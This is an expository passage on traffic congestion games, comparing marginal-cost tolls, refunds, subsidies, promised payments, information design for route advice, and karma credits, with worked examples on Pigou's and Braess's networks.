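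For traffic between two points on a network with affine latencies, marginal-cost tolls can't lower drivers' total cost, counting both travel time and tolls. A driver on a link with traffic x and latency ax + b pays a toll of ax, so her total cost is 2ax + b. If the traffic that would use each link without tolls were halved, this cost would be ax + b, which is the travel time at full traffic without tolls. Half the traffic with tolls therefore bears the same cost per trip as all the traffic without them. Adding the other half can't lower this cost, because the equilibrium cost of a trip never falls as traffic between the two points grows.

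Drivers break even under tolls on Pigou's roads, but on other roads tolls can leave them much worse off. Suppose the wide road gets congested too, and takes 1/2 + y/2 hours with traffic y. Without tolls, two-thirds of the drivers take the narrow road and every trip takes 40 minutes. At the optimum, the drivers split evenly and the average trip takes 37.5 minutes. The marginal-cost tolls are equivalent to 30 minutes on the narrow road and 15 on the wide one, so each driver bears 60 minutes in travel time and tolls to shorten the average trip by 2.5 minutes. A 15-minute toll on the narrow road alone would produce the same traffic, but each driver would still bear 45 minutes.

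The proof also works if every latency has the form ax^p + b with the same p. Cole and colleagues found networks where marginal-cost tolls help even if the money is lost, but they call the example contrived, since its latency functions are close to step functions.

Other tolls can do better, such as the one on Braess's new link that nobody pays. With affine latencies, though, no set of tolls can do better than closing the best choice of roads. With arbitrary latencies, tolls in some networks with n junctions can cut the cost of a trip by a factor of about n/2, even though closing roads in those networks doesn't help. But Cole and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient method for finding tolls can guarantee a significantly better result than charging none.

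Tolls that rise with traffic leave more room for improvement. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Christodoulou and others that, on parallel roads with affine latencies, such tolls can lower the price of anarchy even if toll payments count as a cost and the planner doesn't know the demand. On Pigou's roads, for example, the narrow road could be free up to half load and prohibitively expensive beyond it. Nobody would then pay, and the toll would work as a quota. The planner would still have to decide who gets to use the narrow road.

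### Refunds that leave no group worse off

Equal refunds work on Pigou's roads because all the drivers have the same choice. In a city, such refunds can move money from one group of commuters to another. Jalota and colleagues describe a network that adds a second group, as large as Pigou's, whose only road takes x/2 hours. Their trip takes half an hour, and the marginal-cost toll adds the equivalent of another half-hour, although they have no other road to switch to. If everyone values time equally, tolls across the two groups average 3/8 of an hour per driver, and an equal refund returns that amount to each. Travel time plus toll, minus the refund, then comes to 5/8 of an hour for every driver, which is down from 1 hour for Pigou's drivers but up from 1/2 for the second group.

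Xiaolei Guo and Hai Yang published a remedy in 2010, which Jalota and colleagues build on. Each driver in a group receives

refund = (her cost with tolls) − (her cost before tolls) + (a share of the total saving).

A driver's cost here is her travel time, converted into money, plus any tolls. The first two terms of the formula return each driver to her original cost, and the third makes her better off. The refunds add up to the toll revenue because the first two terms, summed over all drivers, equal the revenue minus the saving in travel time, and the shares add that saving back. The formula therefore works for any tolls that lower the total cost of travel time, and the planner may divide the saving as she likes. In the example the saving is 1/4. If all drivers get equal shares, those in the second group receive 5/8 and Pigou's drivers receive 1/8, and everyone ends up 1/8 better off than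 before the tolls.

To apply the formula, the planner must know each group's origin, destination and value of time. She must also know incomes if she wants to use the saving to reduce inequality, as Jalota and colleagues do. Setting the toll requires much less information. Drivers would also have a reason to lie about their value of time. In the earlier example on Pigou's roads, 80% of drivers value an hour at $10, 20% value it at $40, and the toll is $8. The toll alone lowers the second group's cost from $40 to $16 a trip and leaves the first group's at $10. To divide the saving equally, the planner would have to pay each driver in the first group $6.40 and collect another $17.60 from each driver in the second, on top of the toll, so drivers in the second group would claim to be in the first.

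Unequal shares avoid the extra charge. The planner could give all the revenue to the first group, or $2 each. Or she could give everybody $1.60 without asking drivers anything, and both groups would still gain. Jalota and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Jonas Eliasson that generalises this. If all drivers share an origin and destination, some tolls, combined with equal refunds, reduce total travel time and leave every driver better off. The planner needs the detailed information mainly when people travel between different places, as they do in any city.

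Jalota and colleagues also considered whether a whole group might change routes together to get a larger refund, which no single driver can do. They proved that no group gains by this if the tolls minimise the total cost and each group's share of the saving never rises when that cost rises. Under such tolls, any other choice of routes leaves a smaller saving to share.

Their model assumes a fixed number of trips, and they point out that a city may want to spend the revenue on something else, such as public transport. The guarantee also fails if a city introduces the tolls but doesn't pay the refunds, which would leave low-income drivers worse off than before.

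### Payments compared with tolls

Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021) asked whether tolls or payments work better in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*. They start from the fact that multiplying all of a driver's costs by the same positive number doesn't change which route she prefers. Suppose the toll on Pigou's narrow road is x, so that it varies with the traffic. Drivers then compare a cost of 2x on the narrow road with a cost of 1 on the wide one. Halving both gives x and 1/2, which are the costs with no toll on the narrow road and a payment of 1/2 for taking the wide one. The same method converts any set of tolls into payments without changing the traffic.

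Payments can work as well as tolls while being smaller relative to travel time. Ferguson and colleagues cap the toll or payment on each link at a fixed fraction of its travel time, and prove that under the same cap the best payments always do at least as well as the best tolls. With affine latencies and a cap of one quarter, the worst-case price of anarchy is about 1.16 with tolls and 1.125 with payments. Raising the cap to one half lets payments reach the optimum on every network, while the worst case with tolls is still 1.07. The best payment on each link is then half its travel time when empty, whatever the level of traffic.

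How much this advantage matters depends on whether the cap is the right measure of a budget. On Pigou's roads, the toll and the payment are both worth half an hour at the optimum. The payment looks smaller only because it goes to drivers on a road that takes twice as long. The total depends on how many drivers should take each road. If the narrow road has latency x⁴, the toll raises about 0.54 and the payment costs about 0.27, because only a third of the drivers should take the wide road. In Braess's network, the rule pays every driver half an hour, although a toll on the new link would achieve the same traffic without anyone paying or receiving money.

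Tolls do better than payments when the planner doesn't know how strongly drivers respond to money. Suppose she sets either the toll of x or the payment of 1/2, and drivers care half as much about money as she assumed. Two-thirds of them take the narrow road under the toll, for a total travel time of 0.78, compared with three-quarters and 0.81 under the payment. If they care twice as much as she assumed, the total is again 0.78 with the toll, but the payment draws everyone onto the wide road and the total rises back to 1. The toll raises travel time less in this case because it falls as the narrow road empties. A fixed toll of 1/2 would do no better than the payment, so the advantage in this example comes from varying the charge with traffic.

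Ferguson and colleagues prove a more general result. If a toll and a payment perform equally well when all drivers respond alike, the toll performs at least as well as the payment when their responses differ by unknown amounts. Very large tolls can even remove the problem of differing responses. If the planner charges drivers many times over for both the delay they cause and their own travel time, the tolls matter so much more than the time itself that all drivers rank routes by toll, however sensitive to money they are. This ranking is the one the planner wants. Payments of any size can't achieve this if the planner sets them link by link from the latency functions alone. No city could charge such tolls, so the result mostly shows that tolls have an advantage over payments when drivers' responses are unknown.

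For parallel roads with affine latencies, Ferguson and colleagues calculate the cap above which tolls give a better guarantee than payments. If the most sensitive driver responds four times as strongly as the least sensitive, this threshold is half the travel time, and payments give the better guarantee below it.

### Promises that need not be paid

A planner can sometimes change behaviour by promising a payment she never has to make. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can't change the rules of a game or charge anyone, but whose promises the players believe. In the paper's example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service. A user alone on the fast service gets a payoff of 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider wants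 them to choose different services.

The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user now does best on the fast service whatever the second does. She gets 13 there rather than 4 if the second user chooses the fast service, and 6 rather than 2 if the second user chooses the slow one. For similar reasons, the second user always does best on the slow service. So they choose different services, and the outsider pays nothing.

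Large promises can make collusion profitable, a risk that the example leaves out. If the two users can make a deal, they could both choose the fast service, collect the promised 10 and share a total of 16, compared with 10 if they choose different services. Promises of 1 and 4 would have been enough to steer them and would have left them nothing to gain from colluding.

The price of bringing about a given outcome is the sum, over all players, of the most that each could gain by deviating alone. An outcome therefore costs nothing if and only if it is already an equilibrium. In the example, the users are already in equilibrium when they choose different services, and the promises only remove the doubt about which user will choose which service.

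The optimum on Pigou's roads is not an equilibrium, so the planner has to pay drivers to stay on the wide road. Suppose there are ten drivers, the wide road always takes 1 hour, and the narrow road takes k/10 hours when k drivers use it. With five on each road, a driver who switched from the wide road to the narrow one would cut her trip from 1 hour to 0.6. Each of the five drivers on the wide road must therefore receive 0.4 hours' worth of money, for a total of 2 hours' worth. Total travel time falls from 10 hours at equilibrium to 7.5. As the number of drivers grows, the payment averaged over all drivers approaches 1/4 of an hour's worth, the same as for the ordinary payment on the wide road.

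Free promises are thus useful only where a network has both good and bad equilibria. The standard model with a continuum of drivers never has both, because all its equilibria have the same travel times. With few drivers, equilibria can differ. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, show that when an equilibrium is as inefficient as the theory allows, every driver is indifferent between her current route and her route at the optimum. A very small incentive could then get her to switch.

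Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can see what every player does and that the players trust her to pay. They also show that finding the cheapest promises is computationally hard when she would accept any of several outcomes.

### Offers among the drivers themselves

Without a planner, a large number of drivers are unlikely to pay one another to leave the narrow road, even if fewer cars on it would save time overall. Suppose 1,000 people use the narrow road and one of them moves to the wide one. The others save almost an hour in total but only 3.6 seconds each, so each has little reason to pay and would prefer that someone else did.

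Having only a few players doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2005 the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie analysed games in which players can, before play begins, make binding offers to pay one another for particular actions. They found that the outcome can be inefficient even if everyone knows everything about the game and contracts cost nothing to write. A player can use offers to get others to act in that player's interest, which may not be the group's. An outside planner who only wants to reduce total travel time doesn't have this conflict.

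### Objections to paying drivers

The obvious objection to payments is that somebody has to fund them. On Pigou's roads the planner pays out 1/4, which is part of the drivers' gain of 1/2. If the money comes from general taxation, people who never drive pay commuters to take the slow road. Ferguson and colleagues suggest charging a fixed fee to opt in and paying the subsidies as rebates on it. If every driver pays a fee of 1/4 and those on the wide road get 1/2 back, the result is the paired scheme from the table. But the fee has to be a condition of using the roads, because if it is voluntary, drivers who plan to take the narrow road won't join, and the fees won't cover the rebates.

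On larger networks, tolls on some links can fund payments to drivers on others. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues found tolls that are optimal at every level of demand, and these can include such payments. If all drivers share an origin and destination, the planner can choose the tolls so that she never loses money overall.

Another objection is that payments attract traffic. An extra trip on Pigou's wide road delays nobody and takes an hour, so it is worthwhile only if the driver values it at an hour or more. A toll with no refund leaves that threshold in place, but a payment worth half an hour on the wide road lowers it to half an hour. Suppose the trip is worth 36 minutes to another group of people, a quarter as many as the present drivers. The payment brings them all onto the wide road, where each spends an hour on a trip worth 36 minutes. Measured in hours per present driver, this wastes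 0.1 of the 0.25 that the scheme saves and raises the planner's bill from 0.25 to 0.375.

Refunds have the same drawback in a milder form if only drivers receive them. If these extra people drove, the refund would be 0.2 and a trip would cost 0.8, so they would stay at home, but somebody who valued the trip at 0.9 would still drive. The planner can avoid the problem by giving the refund to every resident, whether or not they drive. Some of the money then goes to people who never paid a toll, and drivers as a group may no longer be better off.

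A planner might try to save money by paying only those drivers who change their behaviour. She would then need to know what they would otherwise have done, and they have a reason to mislead her. But the scheme can fail even if everybody is honest. Suppose the narrow road takes 2x hours, so that half the drivers already use the wide one. The planner offers 1/2 to any driver who switches from the narrow road to the wide one. As these drivers leave, the narrow road gets faster, and the drivers who were already using the wide road, who get no payment, move over to replace them. The two groups end up swapping roads. Every trip still takes an hour, and the planner has paid out 1/4.

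If the second group falsely claimed to have used the narrow road all along, they would qualify too, and the traffic would reach the optimum, with a quarter of the drivers on the narrow road. The planner would do better to pay everyone who takes the wide road, since she can observe that without relying on claims about the past. But she would pay out 3/8, mostly to people who were taking the wide road anyway, to save 1/8 in travel time. A toll of 1/2 on the narrow road would produce the same traffic and raise 1/8.

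## The case for steering drivers by information

Tolls and payments change what a route costs. A planner who knows more about the roads than drivers do can instead influence their routes by choosing what to tell them. Drivers setting out rarely know whether there has been a crash on the bridge or how much the rain has slowed the motorway, so they choose a route partly by guesswork. News about the roads can change their choices and therefore the traffic. This approach requires no payments or tollbooths, and drivers who distrust the advice can ignore it.

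Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, consider this approach promising where a planner can make little use of tolls. They also point out that navigation apps can now send each driver a different message, whereas radio bulletins and roadside signs give everyone the same information.

Information can help only if drivers are unsure about something. In Pigou's original example, drivers already know everything about both roads, so a driver advised to take the wide road will see that the narrow one is quicker. For information to work, conditions must vary from day to day, and the planner must see them before drivers do.

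Telling all drivers the truth may not help, because well-informed drivers still ignore the delay they cause others and can all crowd onto the same clear road. The planner therefore has to work out which messages to send to which drivers to spread the traffic better.

### Information design

Information design means choosing in advance what drivers will hear in each state of the roads. Economists developed the general theory, which they call Bayesian persuasion. Das, Kamenica and Mirka applied it to traffic in 2017 in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, which shows that suitable messages can reduce congestion when road conditions are uncertain. According to *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (2022), they worked out the best signals for two small networks, one resembling Pigou's and the other Braess's. In *Information design for congestion minimization in transportation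 networks*, Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2024) credit them with an early demonstration that public signals, which give every driver the same message, generally do worse than private ones, which can vary by driver.

The model starts with a prior, the probability p(θ) of each state θ of the roads, which everyone knows. The planner announces a signalling rule π(m | θ), the share of drivers who will get message m in state θ. Then she observes the state and sends the messages. Drivers see only their own message, and they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule:

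P(θ | m) = p(θ)·π(m | θ) / Σ p(θ')·π(m | θ'),

where the sum runs over all the states θ'. Suppose that clear days and incident days are equally likely, and that 90% of drivers get a certain message on clear days but only 30% get it on incident days. A driver who receives it then believes that the day is clear with probability 90/(90 + 30), or 75%.

Each driver takes the route with the lowest expected travel time, given her updated beliefs and the other drivers' choices. Traffic is in Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium when no driver, whatever message she received, expects to save time by switching routes. The simplest version of the model assumes that every driver receives the messages, but *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) does not make this assumption.

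A planner could send drivers many kinds of messages, such as expected delays, accident counts or coloured maps, but she only has to consider route recommendations. For any set of messages and the equilibrium it leads to, she can replace each driver's message with the route the driver would have taken after reading it. The driver may then know less, because several messages may have led to the same route. But that route was the driver's best choice after each of those messages, so it is still the best choice when the driver can't tell which of them would have been sent. Drivers therefore follow the recommendations, and the traffic stays the same. This argument is called the revelation principle, and Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025) prove a version of it for a continuum of drivers in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*.

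Drivers must be willing to follow the recommendations, and this is the obedience constraint. Let π_i(θ) be the share of drivers who get a recommendation of route i in state θ, and let c_i(θ) be the travel time on that route when everyone follows the advice. Then for every recommended route i and every alternative j,

Σ p(θ)·π_i(θ)·[c_i(θ) − c_j(θ)] ≤ 0.

The factor p(θ)·π_i(θ) weights each state by how likely it is to have led to the recommendation. The planner minimises average total travel time subject to these constraints.

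### An incident on the fast road

Suppose a slow road always takes 1 hour. If a share x of the drivers uses a fast road, it takes x hours on a clear day and 1 + x hours on a day with an incident. Half of all days have an incident. Drivers know this, but they can't tell in the morning which kind of day it is.

With no information, a driver expects the fast road to take x + 1/2 hours. Half the drivers take it, which makes the expected time 1 hour on both roads. If the planner announces the state to everybody, all drivers take the fast road on clear days, as in Pigou's example, and the slow road on incident days. Every trip still takes an hour, so the announcement saves no time.

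Vaguer announcements do no better. After any public message, drivers attach some probability q to an incident and use the fast road until x + q = 1, so everyone still expects to spend an hour. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis prove that if delay on two roads rises in proportion to traffic, and both roads carry traffic in every state, average travel time is the same under every public signal. With nonlinear delays, the choice of public signal matters, and the best one may reveal all, part or none of the truth.

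At the system optimum, drivers split evenly between the two roads on clear days, as in Pigou's example, and the total travel time is 3/4. On incident days, putting a share x of drivers on the fast road gives a total of x(1 + x) + (1 − x) = 1 + x², which is lowest, at 1, when nobody uses that road. The average over both kinds of day is 0.875.

The planner might try to bring this about by private advice, recommending the fast road to a random half of the drivers on clear days and to nobody on incident days. Drivers who hear "fast" will obey because they know the day is clear, but those who hear "slow" won't. All the drivers hear "slow" on incident days and half of them hear it on clear days, so a driver who hears it believes that the day is clear with probability 1/3. She expects the fast road to take 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6 of an hour, which is less than the slow road takes. Even on incident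 days, the empty fast road would take her exactly an hour, no longer than the slow road.

To make disobedience risky, the planner has to send some drivers onto the fast road on incident days, so that it takes more than an hour. Let c be the share who hear "fast" on clear days and k the share who hear it on incident days. If everyone obeys, the fast road is quicker than the slow one by 1 − c on clear days and slower by k on incident days. Drivers who hear "fast" obey if

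c(1 − c) ≥ k²,

and drivers who hear "slow" obey if

(1 − c)² ≤ k(1 − k).

The average total travel time is 1 − ½[c(1 − c) − k²], so the first condition holds whenever the advice saves any time. The second condition limits the planner, and it holds with equality at her best choice. With s = 1 − c, that equality becomes s² = k − k². The saving is ½[s − s² − k²], which simplifies to ½(s − k), so she maximises √(k − k²) − k. Setting the slope to zero gives 8k² − 8k + 1 = 0, whose relevant solution is k = (2 − √2)/4, or about 0.146. This makes c about 0.646 and the average total travel time (5 − √2)/4, or about 0.896.

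| Policy | Share on fast road, clear day | Share on fast road, incident day | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Full information | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best private advice | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.896 |
| System optimum | 0.50 | 0 | 0.875 |

Private advice thus achieves about 83% of the possible saving, and by the revelation principle, no other kind of message can do better. Varying the two shares at random from day to day wouldn't help, because it would raise travel time and make drivers who hear "slow" less willing to obey.

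The great attraction of this method is that drivers keep the whole gain, because there is no revenue to return. A driver who hears "slow" spends 60 minutes on the road, as she did before. A driver who hears "fast" spends 39 minutes on clear days and 69 on incident days, an average of about 44. If the planner picks the recipients at random each morning, everybody's average trip falls from 60 minutes to 54.

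Steering drivers by information requires the planner to stick to her announced policy. On the morning of an incident, she would do better to keep everyone off the fast road, because the 15% she sends there lose nine minutes each. But if she did this regularly, drivers would realise that ignoring "slow" carried no risk, and the advice would stop working. The best policy also leaves drivers who hear "slow" exactly indifferent between the two roads, so some would switch if they thought incidents were slightly rarer than they are.

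The planner has less influence when incidents are rare. If a share q of days has an incident, the same calculation shows that private advice saves (√q − q)/2, compared with (1 − q)/4 at the optimum. With an incident on one day in ten, private advice achieves 48% of the possible saving, and with one in a hundred, only 18%. As q approaches zero, the example becomes Pigou's, where advice achieves nothing.

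### When advice can reach the optimum

In the incident-day example, no advice could have brought about the optimum exactly. With affine latencies, two roads that both carry traffic at the optimum differ in travel time by half as much as they do when empty, so the road that is quicker when empty is also quicker at the optimum. The fast road is never slower than the other when empty, so at the optimum a driver advised to take the slow road knows that taking the fast one instead can't make her trip longer. For advice to reach the optimum, each road has to be the quicker one on some days.

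Tavafoghi and Teneketzis found the exact condition for two roads, each of which takes its empty time plus its share of the traffic. One road's empty time is constant and the other's varies. Let Δ be the difference between the average empty times and σ² the variance of the one that varies. If both roads carry traffic in every state, private recommendations can bring about the optimum if and only if

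σ² ≥ 2|Δ| − Δ².

If the roads are equally good on average, Δ = 0 and the planner can always reach the optimum, because a driver with no preference needs very little reason to go where the planner wants. The bigger one road's average advantage, the more valuable the planner's knowledge has to be before drivers will take the other road on her advice.

An example from the 2025 paper by Ambrogio and colleagues shows how this works. Each road's travel time in hours is its empty time plus the fraction of drivers who use it. Road A's empty time is 2 hours. Road B's is 1.8 + d hours when B is bad and 1.8 − d when it is good, with equal odds. The average trip takes 2.4 hours with either no information or full information. If d = 0.6, average travel time is lowest when 60% of drivers take A when B is bad and 30% do when B is good. A driver who is privately told to take A therefore thinks B is twice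 as likely to be bad as good. Switching to B would add 0.2 hours to her trip if B is bad and save 0.4 if it is good, so on average she gains nothing by switching and is just willing to follow the advice. For any smaller d above zero, private advice still helps but can't reach the optimum.

At d = 0.6 the average trip falls from 2.4 hours to 2.35, and at d = 0.8 to 2.315. The savings are small because selfish routing wastes little time on these roads. As conditions become more uncertain, the average trip gets shorter under the best private advice but stays the same under full information.

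Ambrogio and colleagues extend the condition to roads that congest at different rates and to larger networks with a single origin and destination. They assume that latencies are affine, that the optimum puts traffic on every route in every state, and that the traffic on the links determines the traffic on each route. The general condition is hard to interpret, so they also give simpler sufficient conditions. For two roads, equal average empty times are enough. For more than two parallel roads, equal averages are enough if the empty times also vary independently of one another.

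Correlation between roads can lead drivers to disregard advice, because advice about one road also gives them information about another. Suppose three roads have equal average travel times, and bad weather slows road 1 somewhat, road 2 by 1.5 times as much, and road 3 not at all. In good weather, roads 1 and 2 both improve, and the optimum puts more traffic on each. A driver told to take road 1 infers that the weather is probably good. Since road 2 gains more from good weather, she expects it to be faster and takes it instead. No signalling rule can reach the optimum in this case.

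With tolls that are constant through the day, drivers may settle into a different equilibrium from the one the planner intended. Steering drivers by information can avoid this problem under some conditions. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that in their model each signalling rule leads to only one equilibrium traffic pattern. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2025), in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, have a related result for a broad class of games that includes congestion games. Under some technical conditions, a planner who can achieve an outcome in one equilibrium can design recommendations that achieve it in every equilibrium.

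### Drivers who learn from experience

Commuters who make the same trip every day may be able to use what they see one day to predict conditions the next. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis studied this with a two-day model in which the state of the risky road on the second day depends on its state on the first. In their simulations, when drivers learn only from the planner's messages, the planner does as well as if each day were separate.

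The planner does worse when drivers also learn from the road. If those who take the risky road discover its condition, some drivers will want to try it on the first day just to find out. The planner's best policy is then sometimes to reveal the condition to everyone on the second day, which removes the reason to experiment. If drivers instead observe how much traffic is on their road, they can infer what the planner knew. In some cases, she does best to keep the first day's traffic the same whatever the road's condition, giving up that day's saving so that she still knows more than the drivers on the second day.

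The planner could influence drivers much more if she could punish disobedience by withholding information in future. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis observe that with patient drivers and a long enough horizon, this threat could induce any routing behaviour she wanted, provided she always knew more than the drivers did. They leave such punishment out of their model because it would require tracking every driver's location and may be undesirable in practice.

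### When public information helps and when it harms

Private advice needs an app or something like it, while a public announcement needs only a sign or a radio. Public announcements achieve nothing in the incident-day example, but they can help in other cases. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2024) considers drivers who know the roads but not how many other people are travelling. One road takes x and the other always takes 5/6. Everybody travels on half of all days, and only a random half of the drivers travel on the other days.

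A driver who is travelling thinks a busy day is twice as likely as a quiet one, because she is twice as likely to travel on a busy day. If everyone who travels takes the first road, the trip takes 1 on a busy day and 1/2 on a quiet one. She therefore expects a travel time of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, the same as on the second road, so without a signal everyone takes the first. Total travel time is 1 on busy days and 1/4 on quiet ones, for an average of 0.625. If an app tells everyone how busy the day is, a sixth of the drivers use the second road on busy days, and the average total falls by 13%, to about 0.542.

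On Braess's network, telling drivers the truth about road conditions can lengthen the average trip. Suppose the link from v to w takes no time on clear days and 1 hour on incident days, with equal odds. Drivers who don't know the state expect the link to take half an hour. When traffic splits evenly over the two old routes, each narrow link also takes half an hour, so the route across would take 1.5 hours, the same as either old route. It would become slower than the old routes if anyone used it, so nobody does, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. If the planner announces the state, everybody uses the link on clear days and spends 2 hours, as in the original paradox. On incident days, trips still take 1.5 hours. The announcement therefore raises the average trip from 1.5 hours to 1.75, and the planner would do best to say nothing.

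The shape of the network explains the difference. A network is series-parallel if one can build it from single links by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. Pigou's network is series-parallel, but Braess's is not. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games*, an earlier paper by the same group, shows that when latencies are affine and their fixed parts vary, full disclosure is always an optimal public signal if and only if the network is series-parallel. Griesbach and colleagues prove the same for unknown demand. Few cities have a series-parallel road network, but the theorem implies only that on other networks full disclosure will not be optimal for some latencies and probabilities. When Griesbach and colleagues computed the best public signals for real road networks with unknown demand, full disclosure was optimal in most cases.

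### Drivers who learn of more routes

An app also shows drivers routes they didn't know existed. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study this second kind of information. Their model has no uncertainty about travel times. Each type of driver knows a certain set of links and can use only the routes those links form. At equilibrium, every driver takes the quickest route she knows. The paradox occurs when a group of drivers learns of additional links and its trips become longer as a result.

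Newly informed drivers can themselves lose. Losses to other drivers are less surprising, because the newcomers crowd a road those drivers already used. A 2015 presentation of the work, *Informational Braess Paradox*, includes an example on Braess's network. The two narrow links and the shortcut between them each take 1 + x, and the two wide links each take 4 + x/2. If half the drivers know about the shortcut, they all use it, and their trips take 5. The other half split evenly over the old routes, and their trips take 5.875.

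Now the second group learns of the shortcut. At the current traffic, it would save any one of them 0.875 units of time, so they start to use it. In the new equilibrium, all the drivers take the shortcut and every trip takes 6 units. Both groups are worse off. If the unit is ten minutes, the first group's trips have gone from 50 minutes to an hour, and the second group's from just under 59 minutes to an hour.

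A network is linearly independent if each of its routes has at least one link that no other route uses, as with any set of parallel roads. The main theorem is that the paradox is impossible on networks that consist of such pieces joined end to end, and that on every other network it occurs for some choice of latency functions. Two pairs of parallel roads, one pair after the other, satisfy this condition, but adding a motorway that bypasses both pairs breaks it. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is difficult to rule out in practice and that route guidance may make traffic worse.

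That warning is fair, but it concerns what could happen rather than what usually does. The theorem allows any latency functions on a network of the wrong shape, and does not show how often real roads have the harmful ones. In perhaps the most relevant case, where only one group lacks full knowledge of the roads and then acquires it, a weaker condition rules out the paradox, namely that the network is series-parallel. Partial knowledge also does not make the worst case any worse. With affine latencies, for example, total travel time is still at most 4/3 of what a planner could achieve by assigning drivers to routes they know.

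Knowing fewer routes can even save time on Pigou's two roads. Alqithami (2026), in *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, supposes that a share α of drivers forgets the narrow road, or uses an app that doesn't show it. These drivers take the wide road and the rest take the narrow one, so α = 1/2 produces the optimal even split. If everyone then remembers the narrow road, the saving disappears. Drivers who had forgotten it still take an hour, while the trips of those who never forgot it lengthen from half an hour to an hour. Total travel time rises, but this is not a paradox in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense, because the drivers who gain information are no worse off. Alqithami proves that, on any network with at least two routes, better recall can raise total travel time for some latencies.

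Forgetting can work here where honest advice can't, because it removes an option without changing drivers' beliefs about the roads. This also makes it fragile, since a driver who looks at a map will find the narrow road again. If the same people forget it every day, they also bear the whole burden of the arrangement.

In Alqithami's fuller model, drivers' memories change over time. They remember the last few routes they took, an app suggests one more each day, and they choose imprecisely among these. In simulations of Pigou's roads in which drivers remember both roads, total travel time is 0.82 instead of 1 because about a quarter of them take the wide road by misjudgement. On a standard test network based on the city of Sioux Falls, the simulated drivers all react at once to the previous day's traffic, and the average daily total is more than twice what the stationary equilibrium would give.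 Alqithami did not calibrate the simulations to real drivers, so the size of these effects means little, but they suggest that giving everyone outdated traffic information at the same time could increase total travel time.

### Finding good signals

A planner with two roads and two states can find the best signals with a little algebra, but finding good public signals on general networks is much harder in the worst case. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (2015) proves that, on networks with linear latencies, it is NP-hard to find a public signal guaranteed to come within any factor below 4/3 of the best one, even if all drivers share an origin and destination. The proof turns the problem of choosing which roads to close, already known to be hard, into a signalling problem.

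Revealing the state to every driver keeps total travel time within a factor of 4/3 of what the best signal could achieve. Drivers who know the state reach an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium, in which total travel time is at most 4/3 of the optimum for that state, and no signal can beat the optimum. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than revealing the state does.

The problem is easier in some special cases. When demand is unknown but has only two possible levels, Griesbach and colleagues give an efficient method that gets as close to the best public signal as the planner likes. For more levels, they use linear programming. Its running time depends on how many different sets of routes drivers might use as their beliefs change. That number can grow exponentially with network size, but on real networks it was small enough for the method to be practical.

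Private signals give the planner many more possibilities to search through, since she has to decide what each driver hears. In Ambrogio and colleagues' 2024 formulation, the obedience constraints are not convex in general, so standard methods may stop at a solution that isn't the best. *Algorithmic Information Design for Singleton Congestion Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2022) studies a finite number of drivers who each choose a single road. It shows how to compute the best public and private signals in polynomial time when there are few roads. When there are many, it is NP-hard to get within a certain constant factor of the best public signal. For private signals, the paper gives only indirect evidence of hardness, namely that a subproblem the natural method relies on is NP-hard.

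The planner's task can become easier if drivers decide whether to follow the advice before they hear it, as they might when subscribing to a service that chooses their routes. *Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (2020) shows that with a finite number of drivers and affine latencies, the best signals of this kind can be computed in polynomial time if all drivers have the same routes to choose from, and are NP-hard to compute otherwise.

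Committing in advance makes no difference in the incident-day example. A driver who doesn't subscribe would always take the fast road, which differs from following the advice only on days when the advice would have been "slow". She therefore subscribes under the same condition as she would obey that advice, and the average total still can't fall below 0.896.

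## The case for credits and priority that money cannot buy

Information can steer drivers only when road conditions vary, and Pigou's two roads are the same every morning. Tolls work there, but they sort drivers by income as well as urgency, because what a driver will pay to save half an hour depends partly on how much money she has. Drivers could instead enter the fast road with karma, engineers' name for a credit that everyone earns in the same way and nobody can buy. Income would then not affect who gets the fast road, which should go to those in the greatest hurry that day.

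### Four days on Pigou's roads

In the simplest version, every driver starts with 2 credits. A trip on the narrow road uses 1 credit, a trip on the wide road earns 1, and no driver's balance may go below zero. When traffic splits evenly, drivers on the narrow road spend as many credits as drivers on the wide road earn, so the total number of credits stays constant.

Half of the drivers are like Ana and half are like Beth. Each woman is in a hurry on half of all days, and an hour then matters three times as much to her as on an ordinary day. Ana values an hour at $10 on an ordinary day and $30 when she is in a hurry. Because Beth has a much higher income, she values it at $40 and $120.

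When traffic splits evenly, the narrow road saves half an hour, which is worth at most $15 to Ana and at least $20 to Beth. A toll that produces this split must fall between these amounts, say $18. Beth then takes the narrow road every day and Ana never does. With karma, each takes it on days when she is in a hurry.

| Day | Who is in a hurry | On the narrow road with the toll | On the narrow road with karma | Credits afterwards (Ana, Beth) |
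|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Beth | Ana | 1, 3 |
| 2 | Beth | Beth | Beth | 2, 2 |
| 3 | Both | Beth | Both | 1, 1 |
| 4 | Neither | Beth | Neither | 2, 2 |

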